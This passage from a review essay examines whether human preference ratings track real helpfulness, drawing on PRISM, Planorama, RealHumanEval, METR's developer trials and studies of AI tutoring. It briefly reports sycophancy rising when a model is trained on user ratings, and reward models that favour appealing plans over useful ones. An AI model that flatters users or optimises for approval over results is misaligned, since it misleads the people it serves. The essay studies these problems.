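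Combinations of traits can also matter more than each trait alone. Young Black raters agreed with one another 1.39 times as much as they agreed with other people, compared with 1.12 times for all Black raters and 1.04 times for Generation Z raters. HUMAINE's formula would not capture such a pattern, because it adds up separate adjustments for age and ethnicity.

DIVE measures perceived harm, and its images were chosen because trained safety raters had disagreed about them. Annotators' backgrounds could matter less when they rate responses to a request to fix a spreadsheet, or more when they rate advice about a family dispute.

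#### Individual taste and topic

*PRISM-X* tested what a developer gains from having information about each user. Each of the 530 returning participants talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was a standard eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The second was a version trained on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, and the third also learned a short numerical profile of each participant from that person's own ratings. The fourth received a written description of the participant in its instructions.

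On a 100-point scale, participants rated the pooled version 4.3 points above the standard model and the individually trained version 5.8 points above it. Individual training therefore added about 1.5 points over pooled training. When participants ranked the models instead, the difference between the pooled and individually trained versions wasn't statistically significant.

Models given only demographic facts, such as the participant's age, gender and employment status, did badly. They averaged 52, compared with 59 for models given a summary of the person's stated preferences and past choices, and 65 for the individually trained version. Length explains part of the lower scores, since the models with written descriptions gave the shortest replies.

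The small gain from individual training has at least two possible explanations, and the results are consistent with both. People may want much the same things from a chatbot, or a small model may have learned little about each person from a few dozen two-year-old ratings.

Some research suggests much larger individual differences, but the evidence is thin. In *Personality Matters* (Yunusov, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 32 students completed four tasks with either GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 and rated its helpfulness out of 5. The two models' averages were almost identical, at 3.87 and 3.85. GPT-4 scored higher among students whom a personality test classed as "Rationals" (4.3 to 3.7), and Claude scored higher among "Idealists" (4.4 to 3.6). But only four students of each type used each model, and nobody used both, so one or two generous raters could produce much of the gap.

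Ratings also depend on the topic. In PRISM, an open model called Zephyr did well in conversations about controversial subjects and poorly when people could ask about anything, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Length, formatting and refusals together accounted for only 6% of the variation in scores.

These studies don't measure how much of the variation in helpfulness judgments comes from each of background, personal taste, topic and inconsistency. Measuring that would require many people to judge the same replies, on several topics, and to repeat some of their judgments. DIVE and *PRISM-X* both suggest that a demographic label only weakly predicts what one person will prefer. This is compatible with HUMAINE's shifts, because a preference too slight to predict one person's choice can still change an average over thousands of people.

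### Preferences that annotators never get to express

Annotators can choose only among the replies they are shown. A grieving annotator might want a reply that draws on her faith, but if every model offers secular comfort, her choice will show only which secular reply she preferred.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how often this happens. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four replies to each. Three replies were prepared to differ in values (for example, one traditional, one secular and one balanced), and the fourth was a Llama model's ordinary reply.

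People within each country differed widely in the values they chose. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests. In English, almost all the answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and away from tradition and economic or physical security. By the researchers' measure, the models matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

The 41% figure is less reliable than it looks because each person saw only about seven requests for each of the two value dimensions. The researchers scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's scores. Even if everyone chose at random, about a quarter of people would average below 0.3 or above 0.7 on a given dimension. Some of the apparent variety could therefore come from people choosing inconsistently, as they sometimes do when asked the same question again.

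The models' replies lack variety regardless of how steady people's choices are. When a model generated four replies in the usual way, by answering the same request repeatedly with some randomness, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one emphasized security 30% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked a single model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%. This method worked better for training than collecting replies from 21 different models, because those models resembled one another.

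The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of replies, so the data can show where people disagree about the same choice. For a developer, changing the replies that annotators compare may be cheaper than changing the annotators, and recruiting a more varied pool achieves little if none of the replies offer what its members want.

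### What averaging does to a divided public

Suppose 60% of people gain 1 unit of benefit from answer A and nothing from B, while the other 40% gain 3 units from B and nothing from A. If everyone picks the answer that helps them more, A wins 60% of comparisons. But A's average benefit is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 units, while B's is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 units.

When 60% of annotators prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, the Bradley–Terry model scores A 0.41 higher. The gap would be the same if B saved the 40% from bankruptcy, because each comparison records which answer a person preferred but not how much was at stake.

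*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what a reward model learns when its input leaves out something that affects annotators' choices. The paper calls this missing information "hidden context". It can be the annotator's identity or mood, or the standard she was asked to apply. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and prefer replies that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and badly hurts those who need the money.

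The researchers proved that standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, named after a voting rule from eighteenth-century France. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers. If there are $n$ answers, then up to a rescaling that doesn't affect the order,

$$\text{Borda}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ beats } b)$$

The probability covers the whole pool, with its hidden differences mixed together. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers is equally likely to appear.

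With two answers, the Borda count picks the majority's favorite. With three, it can pick a different one. Suppose A gives essay tips, B explains the Pell Grant clearly, and C explains it badly. The 60% of students who are well off prefer A, then B, then C. The other 40% prefer B, then C, then A. B wins the Borda count, even though most students prefer A.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
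|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: essay tips | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B: clear explanation of the grant | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C: poor explanation of the grant | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now gets the highest score, although no student's preferences have changed and most still prefer A to B. B moved ahead because it beat C, a third answer that no student ranked first. The change happens to favor the answer with the greater average benefit, but if C had been a second, slightly worse set of essay tips, A's lead would have grown.

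The replies that models happen to generate limit what annotators can choose and also change how the reward model ranks the answers annotators did see.

The result also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the well-off students falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 40% and A would win again. An annotator paid by the hour has little reason to do this, but a company or political group that could send many voters to a public leaderboard might have one.

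Asking annotators for numbers instead of choices would help in principle. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people report how much each answer is worth to them, the standard way of fitting a model to these reports recovers the average benefit. PRISM used a slider partly to capture how strongly people felt. But Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that two people who feel equally strongly may give different scores. An annotator who has only read an answer also may not know what it is worth.

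### Ways to give more people a say

#### Recruiting a representative pool

Kirk and colleagues used PRISM's data to test how recruitment affects which model is chosen. They drew groups of participants at random, found the model each group rated highest on average, and checked how the wider population had rated it. Groups of 100 chose models that the population rated higher than those chosen by groups of 10, 20 or 50. In the US, groups of 100 men chose models that the whole population rated lower than those chosen by representative groups of the same size.

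Groups of 100 white Americans did slightly better for the population as a whole than representative groups, but left non-white participants worse off. A more uniform group may give a steadier estimate of what the majority likes. Representative recruitment can therefore protect a minority without raising the overall average, and a developer who looks only at the average might conclude that such recruitment does harm.

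Whichever group was sampled, no model was everyone's favorite. Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favorite among the up to four models that replied to an opening message.

#### Reweighting the annotators a developer already has

Reweighting an existing pool of annotators costs less than recruiting a new one. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) uses sortition, a method for choosing citizens' assemblies by lottery, with quotas that make the panel resemble the population. The paper applies it to 1,394 PRISM participants, with US quotas for seven traits, including age, education and religion.

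In one version, they drew a single panel of 145 people and trained a model only on that panel's choices. In the other, they kept everyone but weighted each person by the probability that the lottery would select them. If $\pi_i$ is that probability, $k$ is the size of the panel and $L_i$ is the average training penalty on person $i$'s choices, the second version minimizes

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i$$

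This equals the average penalty over all the panels the lottery might draw, so it uses all the data and doesn't depend on a single draw.

The researchers tested the models using 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 3,000 questions based on the principles and judged which model's answers followed them best. The reweighted model beat the ordinary one 52.0% of the time, and the model trained on the panel beat it 61.8% of the time.

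The first result is a small gain, and demographics may not account for all of it. The weighted version also gave each person's comparisons the same total influence before applying the lottery weights, while the ordinary version gave more influence to people who supplied more comparisons. The second result is larger but comes from a single panel, and the main experiment has no randomly drawn panel of the same size for comparison. Only 56 of the 145 members came from PRISM's US study. The rest matched American quotas but lived mainly in the UK and other countries, so a panel can match a country's demographic profile even when many of its members live elsewhere.

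Reweighting also can't account for how strongly people prefer an answer. In the example with answers A and B, 60% and 40% are already the correct shares of the population, so a perfectly weighted pool would still choose A.

#### Keeping disagreement in the reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested distributional reward models, which predict a spread of scores for each answer. They used Bai and colleagues' data, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The models identified where these two standards conflicted. Penalizing answers with a wide range of scores also made the reward model much less likely to favor harmful replies to prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving them.

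Such a penalty suits safety better than helpfulness. Information about the Pell Grant also divides opinion, so a developer who avoided every divisive answer would leave it out. A wide range is more useful as a signal to ask the student about her circumstances.

Another option is to train a separate reward model for each group of like-minded annotators. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9%. The 60 annotators were simulated and programmed to prefer concise, detailed or technical replies. Since these preferences were designed to conflict, it isn't surprising that three models did better than one. The single model was also a weak baseline, because it did worse than chance.

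Fitting a separate model to each group's choices doesn't settle whose preference should count for more, because neither the choices nor the resulting scores show that one group gains three times as much as the other.

#### Personalizing the model

Personalization avoids some of the conflict, because the student who needs a grant and the one who doesn't can receive different answers. *PRISM-X* suggests that the benefit is modest so far. Compared with the standard model, participants said they would pay 43 cents a week more for the individually trained model and 33 cents more for the pooled one. They were also more comfortable with systems that learn from ratings and stated wishes (an average score of 74 out of 100) than with systems that infer their preferences from demographics or chat history (53).

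The same study suggests that simulated users, which many papers on personalization rely on, may be good enough to compare models on average but not to show that a method serves individuals. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's demographics, values and description of an ideal AI system. As a group, the simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as the real ones. But they picked the same favorite as the person they were imitating only 32% of the time, when chance would give 25%. When they saw the person's actual conversations, they matched 40% of the time. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 69% of the time.

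| Approach | Whose preferences trained it | Who or what judged the result |
|---|---|---|
| Sortition and reweighting (Sana and colleagues) | Real PRISM participants | An AI judge, using principles that Americans had voted on |
| Distributional reward model (Siththaranjan and colleagues) | Real annotators | Tests of the reward model |
| Separate reward models (Gopinadh and colleagues) | Simulated annotators | Simulated annotators |
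| Individual training (*PRISM-X*) | Real PRISM participants | The same people two years later |

### Whether a fairer pool is also a better judge

If a perfectly representative sample of 1,000 people compared the two replies to the tenant who wants her deposit back, and 70% chose the formal letter, a developer would know the public's preference to within about three percentage points. But the letter would still leave out the bank details the landlord needs to pay her, so she would still be waiting for her money.

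A more representative group of annotators can correct errors that come from leaving people out, but not errors that nearly everyone makes. The crowdworkers who overlooked mistakes in confidently worded texts probably didn't do so because they were too young or too American. In *PRISM-X*, training on ratings from people in dozens of countries raised the model's sycophancy by half a point on a ten-point scale, according to an AI grader. Participants also gave higher ratings to more sycophantic replies, even after the researchers accounted for length.

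A broader pool of annotators can be more accurate when its members know different things. People who have applied for financial aid know which explanation of the Pell Grant would have helped them, and some raters can spot a stereotype that others miss. But this is a reason to find people with relevant experience, who might be 3% of the population and would then get only 3% of the votes in a pool that matched the census.

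Representation can also be justified apart from accuracy, because people can reasonably claim a say in systems that affect them. On questions such as how a chatbot should discuss abortion, there may be no later result that proves one group right. Kirk and colleagues defend broad participation partly as a matter of justice, but warn that people's preferences can conflict with their own interests.

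Even the preferences of the person being helped may be a poor guide to what helps in practice. In Planorama, an experiment with AI-written plans for solving problems, users did about as well with plans they disliked as with plans they preferred. To test whether a group's choices at least predict what helps that group, a researcher could have low-income students choose between two explanations of the Pell Grant, give each student one of them at random, and count how many apply.

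## Experiments that compare preferred help with help that works

To find out whether people prefer the help that works, researchers have to record both which help people prefer and what happens when they use it. Few experiments do this. In some, people chose between two pieces of help or rated one. In others, they only estimated how much a tool had helped them. Researchers can learn less from these estimates about the choices that go into preference data.

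### A vote, then a plan to follow

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, built a website called Planorama to test directly whether the help people prefer is the help that works. On the site, 126 people from university courses and online forums answered questions that take several steps. The researchers used 150 math problems and 150 trivia questions, all of which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had got wrong when it answered directly. One trivia question required people to work out who performed the song "Wrecking Ball", whom that performer married and which country the spouse is a citizen of, and then count the stars on that country's flag.

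For each question, a language model wrote two plans, each a short list of steps that leads to the answer without revealing it. A participant read the question and both plans, then voted for the plan she thought would help her answer more quickly and accurately, or called a tie. The website then gave her one of the two plans at random, whatever her vote. She saw the steps one at a time, next to a calculator for math or a search tool for trivia, and had three minutes to answer.

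The random assignment is the experiment's main strength. If people had followed the plans they chose, they might have tried harder, and the researchers couldn't have separated the effect of the plan from the effect of motivation. Voting doesn't seem to have changed the results, since participants who never voted did about as well. Participants followed plans 4,388 times and made 5,584 comparisons.

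#### Separating the plan from the person

Nobody could try both plans for a question, because the first attempt might give away the answer. A different small group therefore followed each plan, and one group might happen to contain better problem-solvers. Balepur and colleagues corrected for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of test items together. The chance that person $j$ gets item $i$ right is

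$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_i(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the person's skill and $\beta_i$ is the difficulty of the item, which is a question paired with one of its plans. $\gamma_i$ sets how sharply success depends on skill. The formula resembles the Bradley–Terry model, except that it compares a person with an item instead of comparing two answers.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 for both plans. Plan A went to strong solvers with a skill of 1, and 80% of them answered correctly. Plan B went to weaker solvers with a skill of −0.5, and 60% of them answered correctly. The formula gives plan A a difficulty of −0.39 and plan B a lower difficulty of −0.91, even though plan A had the higher success rate. Someone of average skill (0) would succeed 60% of the time with plan A and 71% with plan B, so plan B is more helpful.

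The researchers also used the time $t$ that people took when they answered correctly. In simplified form, they assumed that

$$\log t_{ij} \sim \text{Normal}\big(\mu + \gamma_i(\beta_i - \theta_j),\ \sigma^2\big)$$

People answer faster when they are more skilled or the item is easier. A low $\beta$ therefore means that people answered more accurately and more quickly than their skill alone would predict. Both plans in a pair are for the same question, so the one with the lower $\beta$ is labeled "more helpful". The researchers also tried labels based on accuracy alone, time alone and simple averages, and reached the same conclusions.

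#### How often the votes were right

The table shows how often each guide picked the plan labeled more helpful. Guessing would give 50%, and a tie counts as half a match. The agent is a program that used GPT-4o to follow the plans itself, with the same kinds of tools. The six reward models had all done well on RewardBench.

| Guide | Math | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' majority vote | 52.0% | 55.7% |
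| GPT-4o's opinion of which plan would help a person | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| The plan with which the GPT-4o agent did better | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Six reward models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |

Balepur and colleagues warn that reward models favor plans that people like over plans that help them, so a model trained on reward model scores may only look helpful. Their trivia results support this. On average, the reward models chose the plan participants voted for in 63% of trivia pairs and the more helpful plan in 52%. In math the averages were close, at 58% and 56%.

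All six reward models did worse than guessing, picking the plan that helped the agent on only 35–43% of pairs. In trivia, this may be partly because the models tended to prefer plans with more steps, while the agent did better with fewer.

#### Small groups and noisy labels

With 150 pairs per subject, the standard error of a match rate near 50% is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 150}$, or about 4 points, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The votes' true match rate could be from 44% to 60% in math and from 48% to 64% in trivia. The match rate for the two subjects together is 53.8%, with a range of 48% to 59%.

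The labels are uncertain too. Spread over 600 plans, 4,388 attempts come to about seven per plan, although a table in the paper's appendix gives eight or nine. Suppose one plan lets 75% of people answer correctly and the other 60%. With seven people per plan, the better plan comes out ahead only about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. Even a perfect judge of plans would then match the labels on just 73% of pairs. More generally, if a guide picks the better plan with probability $a$, the label is right with probability $c$, and their errors are unrelated, then

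$$P(\text{match}) = ac + (1-a)(1-c)$$

If $c$ is 0.73, a match rate of 53.8% means that the votes favored the better plan 58% of the time. A match rate of 59%, the top of the range, would raise that to 70%. The combined result makes an accuracy of 80% unlikely, because votes that accurate would have matched about 64% of the labels.

These corrections depend on an invented gap of 15 points between the plans. If the real gaps were smaller, the labels would be worse. The real labels also use speed, which should make them better.

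The appendix reports a Fleiss' kappa of 1.0, which measures agreement between five runs of the same statistical model on the same data. The appendix doesn't test whether a second group of users would have produced the same labels.

Balepur and colleagues also take the clear gap in results between the better and worse plans in each pair as a sign that the plans really differed. But they sorted the plans by those same results, which would produce a gap even between identical plans. Two identical plans with a 70% success rate, tried seven times each, would differ by nearly 20 percentage points on average.

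The labels can't be pure noise, because the agent's attempts were separate from the users' and still matched the labels on 62.7% of trivia pairs. The paper's conclusion that the link between preference and helpfulness "completely fails" for these plans is still too strong, because the votes, though a weak guide, could have been somewhat better than chance.

#### Whether people know what helps them

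A majority vote could fail to identify the more helpful plan even if each person knew which plan suited them. To check whether people did know, Balepur and colleagues compared people who happened to get the plan they had voted for with people who got the other one. Accuracy and speed were about the same in both groups.

This test avoids the noisy labels because it pools attempts across many plans instead of deciding a winner for each pair. It would still miss a modest ability to choose the better plan. If the better plan in each pair raised accuracy by 10 points and people picked it 60% of the time, those who got their preferred plan would do only 2 points better than those who got the other one. But with a benefit that small, following people's choices would have helped them very little.

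#### A popular plan that failed

One math problem is to find how many three-pointers a basketball player averaged per game if she scored 345 points in 15 games, with 4 free throws and 5 two-point baskets per game. Most participants voted for a plan that starts with the total score and subtracts 60 points for free throws and 150 for two-pointers. This leaves 135 points, or 45 three-pointers, which the plan then divides by 15 games. The other plan starts with the average of 23 points per game and subtracts 4 and 10, which leaves 9 points, or 3 three-pointers.

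Both plans lead to the right answer, but only 30% of the people who followed the popular plan got it right on their first try, while everyone who followed the other plan did. The researchers suspect that people chose the more familiar method. The smaller numbers in the other plan may also have made mistakes less likely.

The researchers examined 100 failed attempts on the least helpful plans and found that people and the agent usually went wrong while carrying out a correct step. One participant had to multiply by the number of letters in "Jessica" and used six instead of seven. A developer who checked only whether the plans were correct would have missed these errors.

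Other flaws appeared only when someone used the plan. One trivia question required finding the country where the Auckland Aces' sport originated. Participants preferred a plan that did this in a single search, but when one of them tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page. The less popular plan split the search in two, and everyone who used it succeeded.

Participants also responded to surface cues. They favored plans with fewer steps. In math they also favored less varied wording, and in trivia they favored plans that repeated the question's words. Five such features explained 12–14% of the variation in votes, compared with 5% of the variation in helpfulness for trivia and almost none for math. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because noisy helpfulness labels are hard to predict from any features. In trivia, the preference for shorter plans served people well, since those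 plans were also more helpful.

### Programmers who accept, copy and rate

Programmers show what they think of a model's help by using it or ignoring it. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave 243 programmers, most of them computer science students, 35 minutes to solve as many coding tasks as they could. Thirty-nine worked without AI. Each of the others used one model, either through autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types, or through chat.

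The researchers recorded how often programmers accepted autocomplete suggestions and copied code from chat replies, then asked them to rate the assistant's helpfulness out of 10. They compared these figures with the time each task took, which averaged 400 seconds without AI. They tested a larger (34b) and a smaller (7b) version of CodeLlama, Meta's family of coding models.

| Model | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied | Rating | Change in time per task |
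|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 35% | 5.1 | −78 seconds (p = 0.04) |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 27% | 3.3 | −64 seconds (p = 0.12) |
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 29% | 4.2 | +10 seconds |
| GPT-4o (chat only) | – | – | 6.9 | −60 seconds (p = 0.10) |

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences don't correlate with their performance. Their main example is CodeLlama-34b, which seems to have saved programmers about a minute per task, even though programmers accepted its suggestions least often and rated it lowest. GPT-3.5 doesn't fit this conclusion, because it came first on every measure among the three models with complete figures.

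The comparison between the two CodeLlama models is also less clear than it looks in the table. In chat, programmers with the larger model finished tasks 23% faster than those with the smaller one (95% interval, 3% to 39%). They copied its code slightly less often, 27% against 29%, but neither that difference nor the one in accepted suggestions (p = 0.19) is statistically significant. The data therefore suggest that programmers failed to favor the more useful model, but don't establish that they preferred the less useful one.

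Programmers also showed a clear preference for GPT-3.5, accepting its suggestions three times as often as CodeLlama-34b's (p < 0.001), but the difference in results was small and uncertain. In chat, those using GPT-3.5 were 8% faster, with an interval from 11% slower to 25% faster.

Speed may explain some of the dislike. In chat, CodeLlama-34b took about 10 seconds to reply, twice as long as CodeLlama-7b or GPT-3.5. When the researchers asked what could be better, six of its users mentioned the delay, compared with two and one for the other models. Users can reasonably rate an assistant lower for being slow, but a developer would be wrong to read that rating as a judgment of its code.

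Delay can't explain the low acceptance rate in autocomplete, where the complaints were different. In 54% of the comments on CodeLlama-34b, programmers said its suggestions ignored the surrounding code or the task, compared with 32% for CodeLlama-7b and 28% for GPT-3.5. But programmers kept the suggestions they accepted from CodeLlama-34b more often than those they accepted from CodeLlama-7b. A suggestion that programmers keep is probably better evidence of help than one they accept and then delete.

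The results for productivity are also uncertain. Only GPT-3.5's time saving was statistically significant, and no model led programmers to complete significantly more tasks. Participants completed fewer than four tasks each on average, which makes differences hard to detect. Preferences could easily fail to match the productivity results because the measure is so noisy.

In the clearest mismatch between preference and performance, programmers rated chat as much more helpful than autocomplete (p < 0.001) but performed about equally well with both.

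### Mnemonics that students liked

Before Planorama, some of the same researchers tested whether students know what helps them memorize words. In *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024), 45 students used a flashcard app to learn vocabulary for the GRE, a graduate admissions exam. A mnemonic links a difficult word to an easier one. For example, "benevolent" sounds like "benefit", and a boss who gives employees benefits is kind.

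A student who got a card wrong saw one of two AI-written mnemonics for the word and rated it from 1 to 5. The app kept showing the card until the student got it right, then showed both mnemonics and asked which would help more. The researchers counted a mnemonic as better for learning if students who saw it needed fewer attempts on average.

| Comparison, leaving out ties | Pairs | Same winner |
|---|---|---|
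| Votes and ratings | 80 | 67.5% |
| Ratings and learning | 73 | 50.7% |
| Votes and learning | 59 | 40.7% |

With 59 pairs, the margin of error on the 40.7% is about 13 points either way, so the result is compatible with guessing and doesn't establish that students preferred the worse mnemonics. The learning results must also be noisy, because the researchers had an average of only 3.6 judgments or results per pair. Unlike Planorama, this analysis didn't adjust for some students learning faster than others.

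The researchers also compared each student's rating of a mnemonic with the number of attempts that student then needed. If students knew what helped, higher ratings would go with fewer attempts. The correlation was near zero, at −0.06, but it pools easy and hard words, and quick and slow students, which could hide a modest link.

The study measured real preferences, and the students were the users. However, it measured only how quickly students learned a word while studying, not whether they remembered it on the day of the exam. The researchers then trained a model on votes, ratings and learning combined. They tested it mainly by asking GPT-4 which mnemonics were better, so it is still unclear whether students learn more from the model's mnemonics.

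### Developers who thought they were faster

People can misjudge a tool even after hours of working with it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, studied 16 software developers working on 246 real tasks. The tasks came from large projects the developers had worked on for an average of five years. The developers listed the tasks and predicted how long each would take, and then a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on it. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

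The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. But they were wrong about how AI would affect those times.

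A developer does each task only once, either with AI or without it, so she never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Screen recordings showed that when developers used AI, they spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more on prompting, waiting, checking output and doing nothing. Some told the researchers that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken easier work for faster work.

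This trial measured perceived benefit rather than preference, because nobody compared two answers. Developers were mistaken only about how Cursor affected their time. They tended to keep using it, which could be sensible if they valued the lower effort. Becker and colleagues also caution that the slowdown may not apply to people working on small projects or unfamiliar code.

#### The 2026 follow-up

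In a February update, METR (2026) gives the original slowdown a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The slowdown may therefore have been slight. Its size is much less certain than the developers' misjudgment, because even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving they thought they had made.

The update also reports a second study, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten developers who returned from the first study took 18% less time on tasks (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

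METR regards these figures as very weak evidence, and probably too low. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and the pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. The developers' preference for working with AI therefore removed many of the tasks on which it might have helped most.

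The 2025 result is therefore poor evidence about current tools. The 18% estimate is close to the saving that the original group wrongly believed in, so a similar belief might now be roughly right.

People's estimates of the speedup from AI have also grown. In a May survey, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR tentatively doubts that the gains are as large as respondents reported. When asked how much AI had increased the value of their work, METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

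### Better practice and worse tests

Finishing an exercise and learning from it are different goals for a student, and help with one can harm the other. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this with high-school math in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes a randomized trial with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a large school in Turkey in fall 2023.

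KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* describes an experiment in which students practiced with a version of ChatGPT, with a tutor version that gave hints without revealing the answer, or without AI. All three groups then took a test on the same topics. The ChatGPT group solved 48% more practice problems than the group without AI but scored 17% worse on the test. The tutor group solved 127% more practice problems than the group without AI but did no better on the test.

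If students without AI had solved 30 of 100 practice problems, the ChatGPT group would have solved about 44 and the tutor group about 68. Anyone who judged the help by the finished exercises would have ranked both versions above working alone, but neither raised test scores.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, suggests that students used the model as a "crutch" while practicing. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that students who used AI were also too optimistic about how well they were learning. Their judgments, like the developers' estimates, reflect perceived benefit. The students didn't choose between the two versions, so the trial can't show which they would have preferred.

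*Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025), a smaller study of an AI tutor for mathematical proofs, found a similar but less clear pattern. Among its 148 students, those with the tutor did significantly better on homework. The effect on exams wasn't significant, which could mean there was none or the study was too small to find it. In interviews, 19 students described the tool as effective for their learning needs, though some worried about relying on it too much.

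The problem may extend beyond experiments. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, examined 3.2 million learning records from ALEKS, an online math program. After ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% over eleven quarters. The researchers compared word problems with interactive graph problems, which are harder to hand to a chatbot. They conclude that students also learned less. The records contain no ratings or votes, so they don't show what students thought of the help.

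### When approval and results agree

Several studies found that people approved of AI help that worked. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports on a trial in UK schools, where human tutors supervised LearnLM, a Google model designed for teaching. The tutors approved the vast majority of its draft messages without changes. Students tutored by LearnLM corrected their misconceptions just as well as students who had only human tutors.

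In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay with or without AI. Those with AI enjoyed learning more and scored higher on a test they took without it, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. The advantage lasted among students who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them, although these groups may have differed in other ways.

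| Study | What people expressed | Result | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balepur and colleagues | Preference between two plans, before use | Accuracy and speed | Weak at best |
| *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* | Preferences and ratings, while studying | Attempts needed to learn a word | None detected |
| Mozannar and colleagues | Acceptance, copying and ratings | Time and tasks completed | Mixed |
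| Becker and colleagues | Belief about time saved | Time taken | No |
| Bastani and colleagues | Belief about learning | Test without AI | No |
| *Generative AI alone may not be enough* | Opinions in interviews | Homework and exams | On homework only |
| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | Tutors' approval | Misconceptions corrected | Yes, on average |
| Contractor and Reyes | Enjoyment | Test without AI | Yes, on average |

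The last two studies show that a tool people approved of also worked on average. They don't show that the students who enjoyed AI most learned most, or that a tutor could have picked the better of two acceptable messages. Preference data depend on people's ability to make that kind of choice, which only Planorama and the mnemonic study tested directly.

Knowledge of the task may also matter. The UK tutors knew the subject and how to teach it, and they could see the student's side of the conversation. But METR's developers misjudged the help they got even though they knew their projects extremely well. A tutor judges whether a message suits a student, which is partly visible in the message, whereas the developers had to estimate how long their work would have taken under conditions they never saw.

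Whether a user can tell if a chatbot helped also depends on her goal. A student who only wants to finish her exercises can tell whether ChatGPT helped, because she has the answers. If she wants to learn, she has to work without the chatbot to find out. A conversation that makes her exercises easier may feel equally helpful in both cases.

People seem able to reject help that is plainly bad. In the mnemonic study, the researchers sometimes paired a normal mnemonic with an obviously poor one as a check, and 45 of 47 students passed. In Planorama, only seven people failed the attention checks, some of which included a clearly incorrect plan. Votes became unreliable when both options were reasonable, and annotators are likely to see more such pairs as models improve.

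## Ratings given by users themselves

Users who rate a chatbot's reply are judging help with their own problem, whereas annotators and most participants in experiments judge help with problems that someone else gave them. A tenant who asks for a message to her landlord knows how the landlord talks and whether she burned the worktop, even if she mentions neither. If she gives a scathing draft a thumbs-up, the approval comes from the person who needed the message.

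A user who asks for help writing to her landlord usually rates the draft before the landlord has answered, so she, like an annotator, rates it without knowing the result. She has probably seen only one draft. Rating is also optional, so developers get ratings only from users who choose to give them.

### What clicks, messages and return visits record

In an A/B test, a developer gives an update to a small share of users before releasing it to everyone, and compares their behavior with that of other users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between replies shown side by side, and usage patterns.

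OpenAI considers the thumbs-down useful because it usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret because the user may have checked the answer and found it correct, or may have liked its tone.

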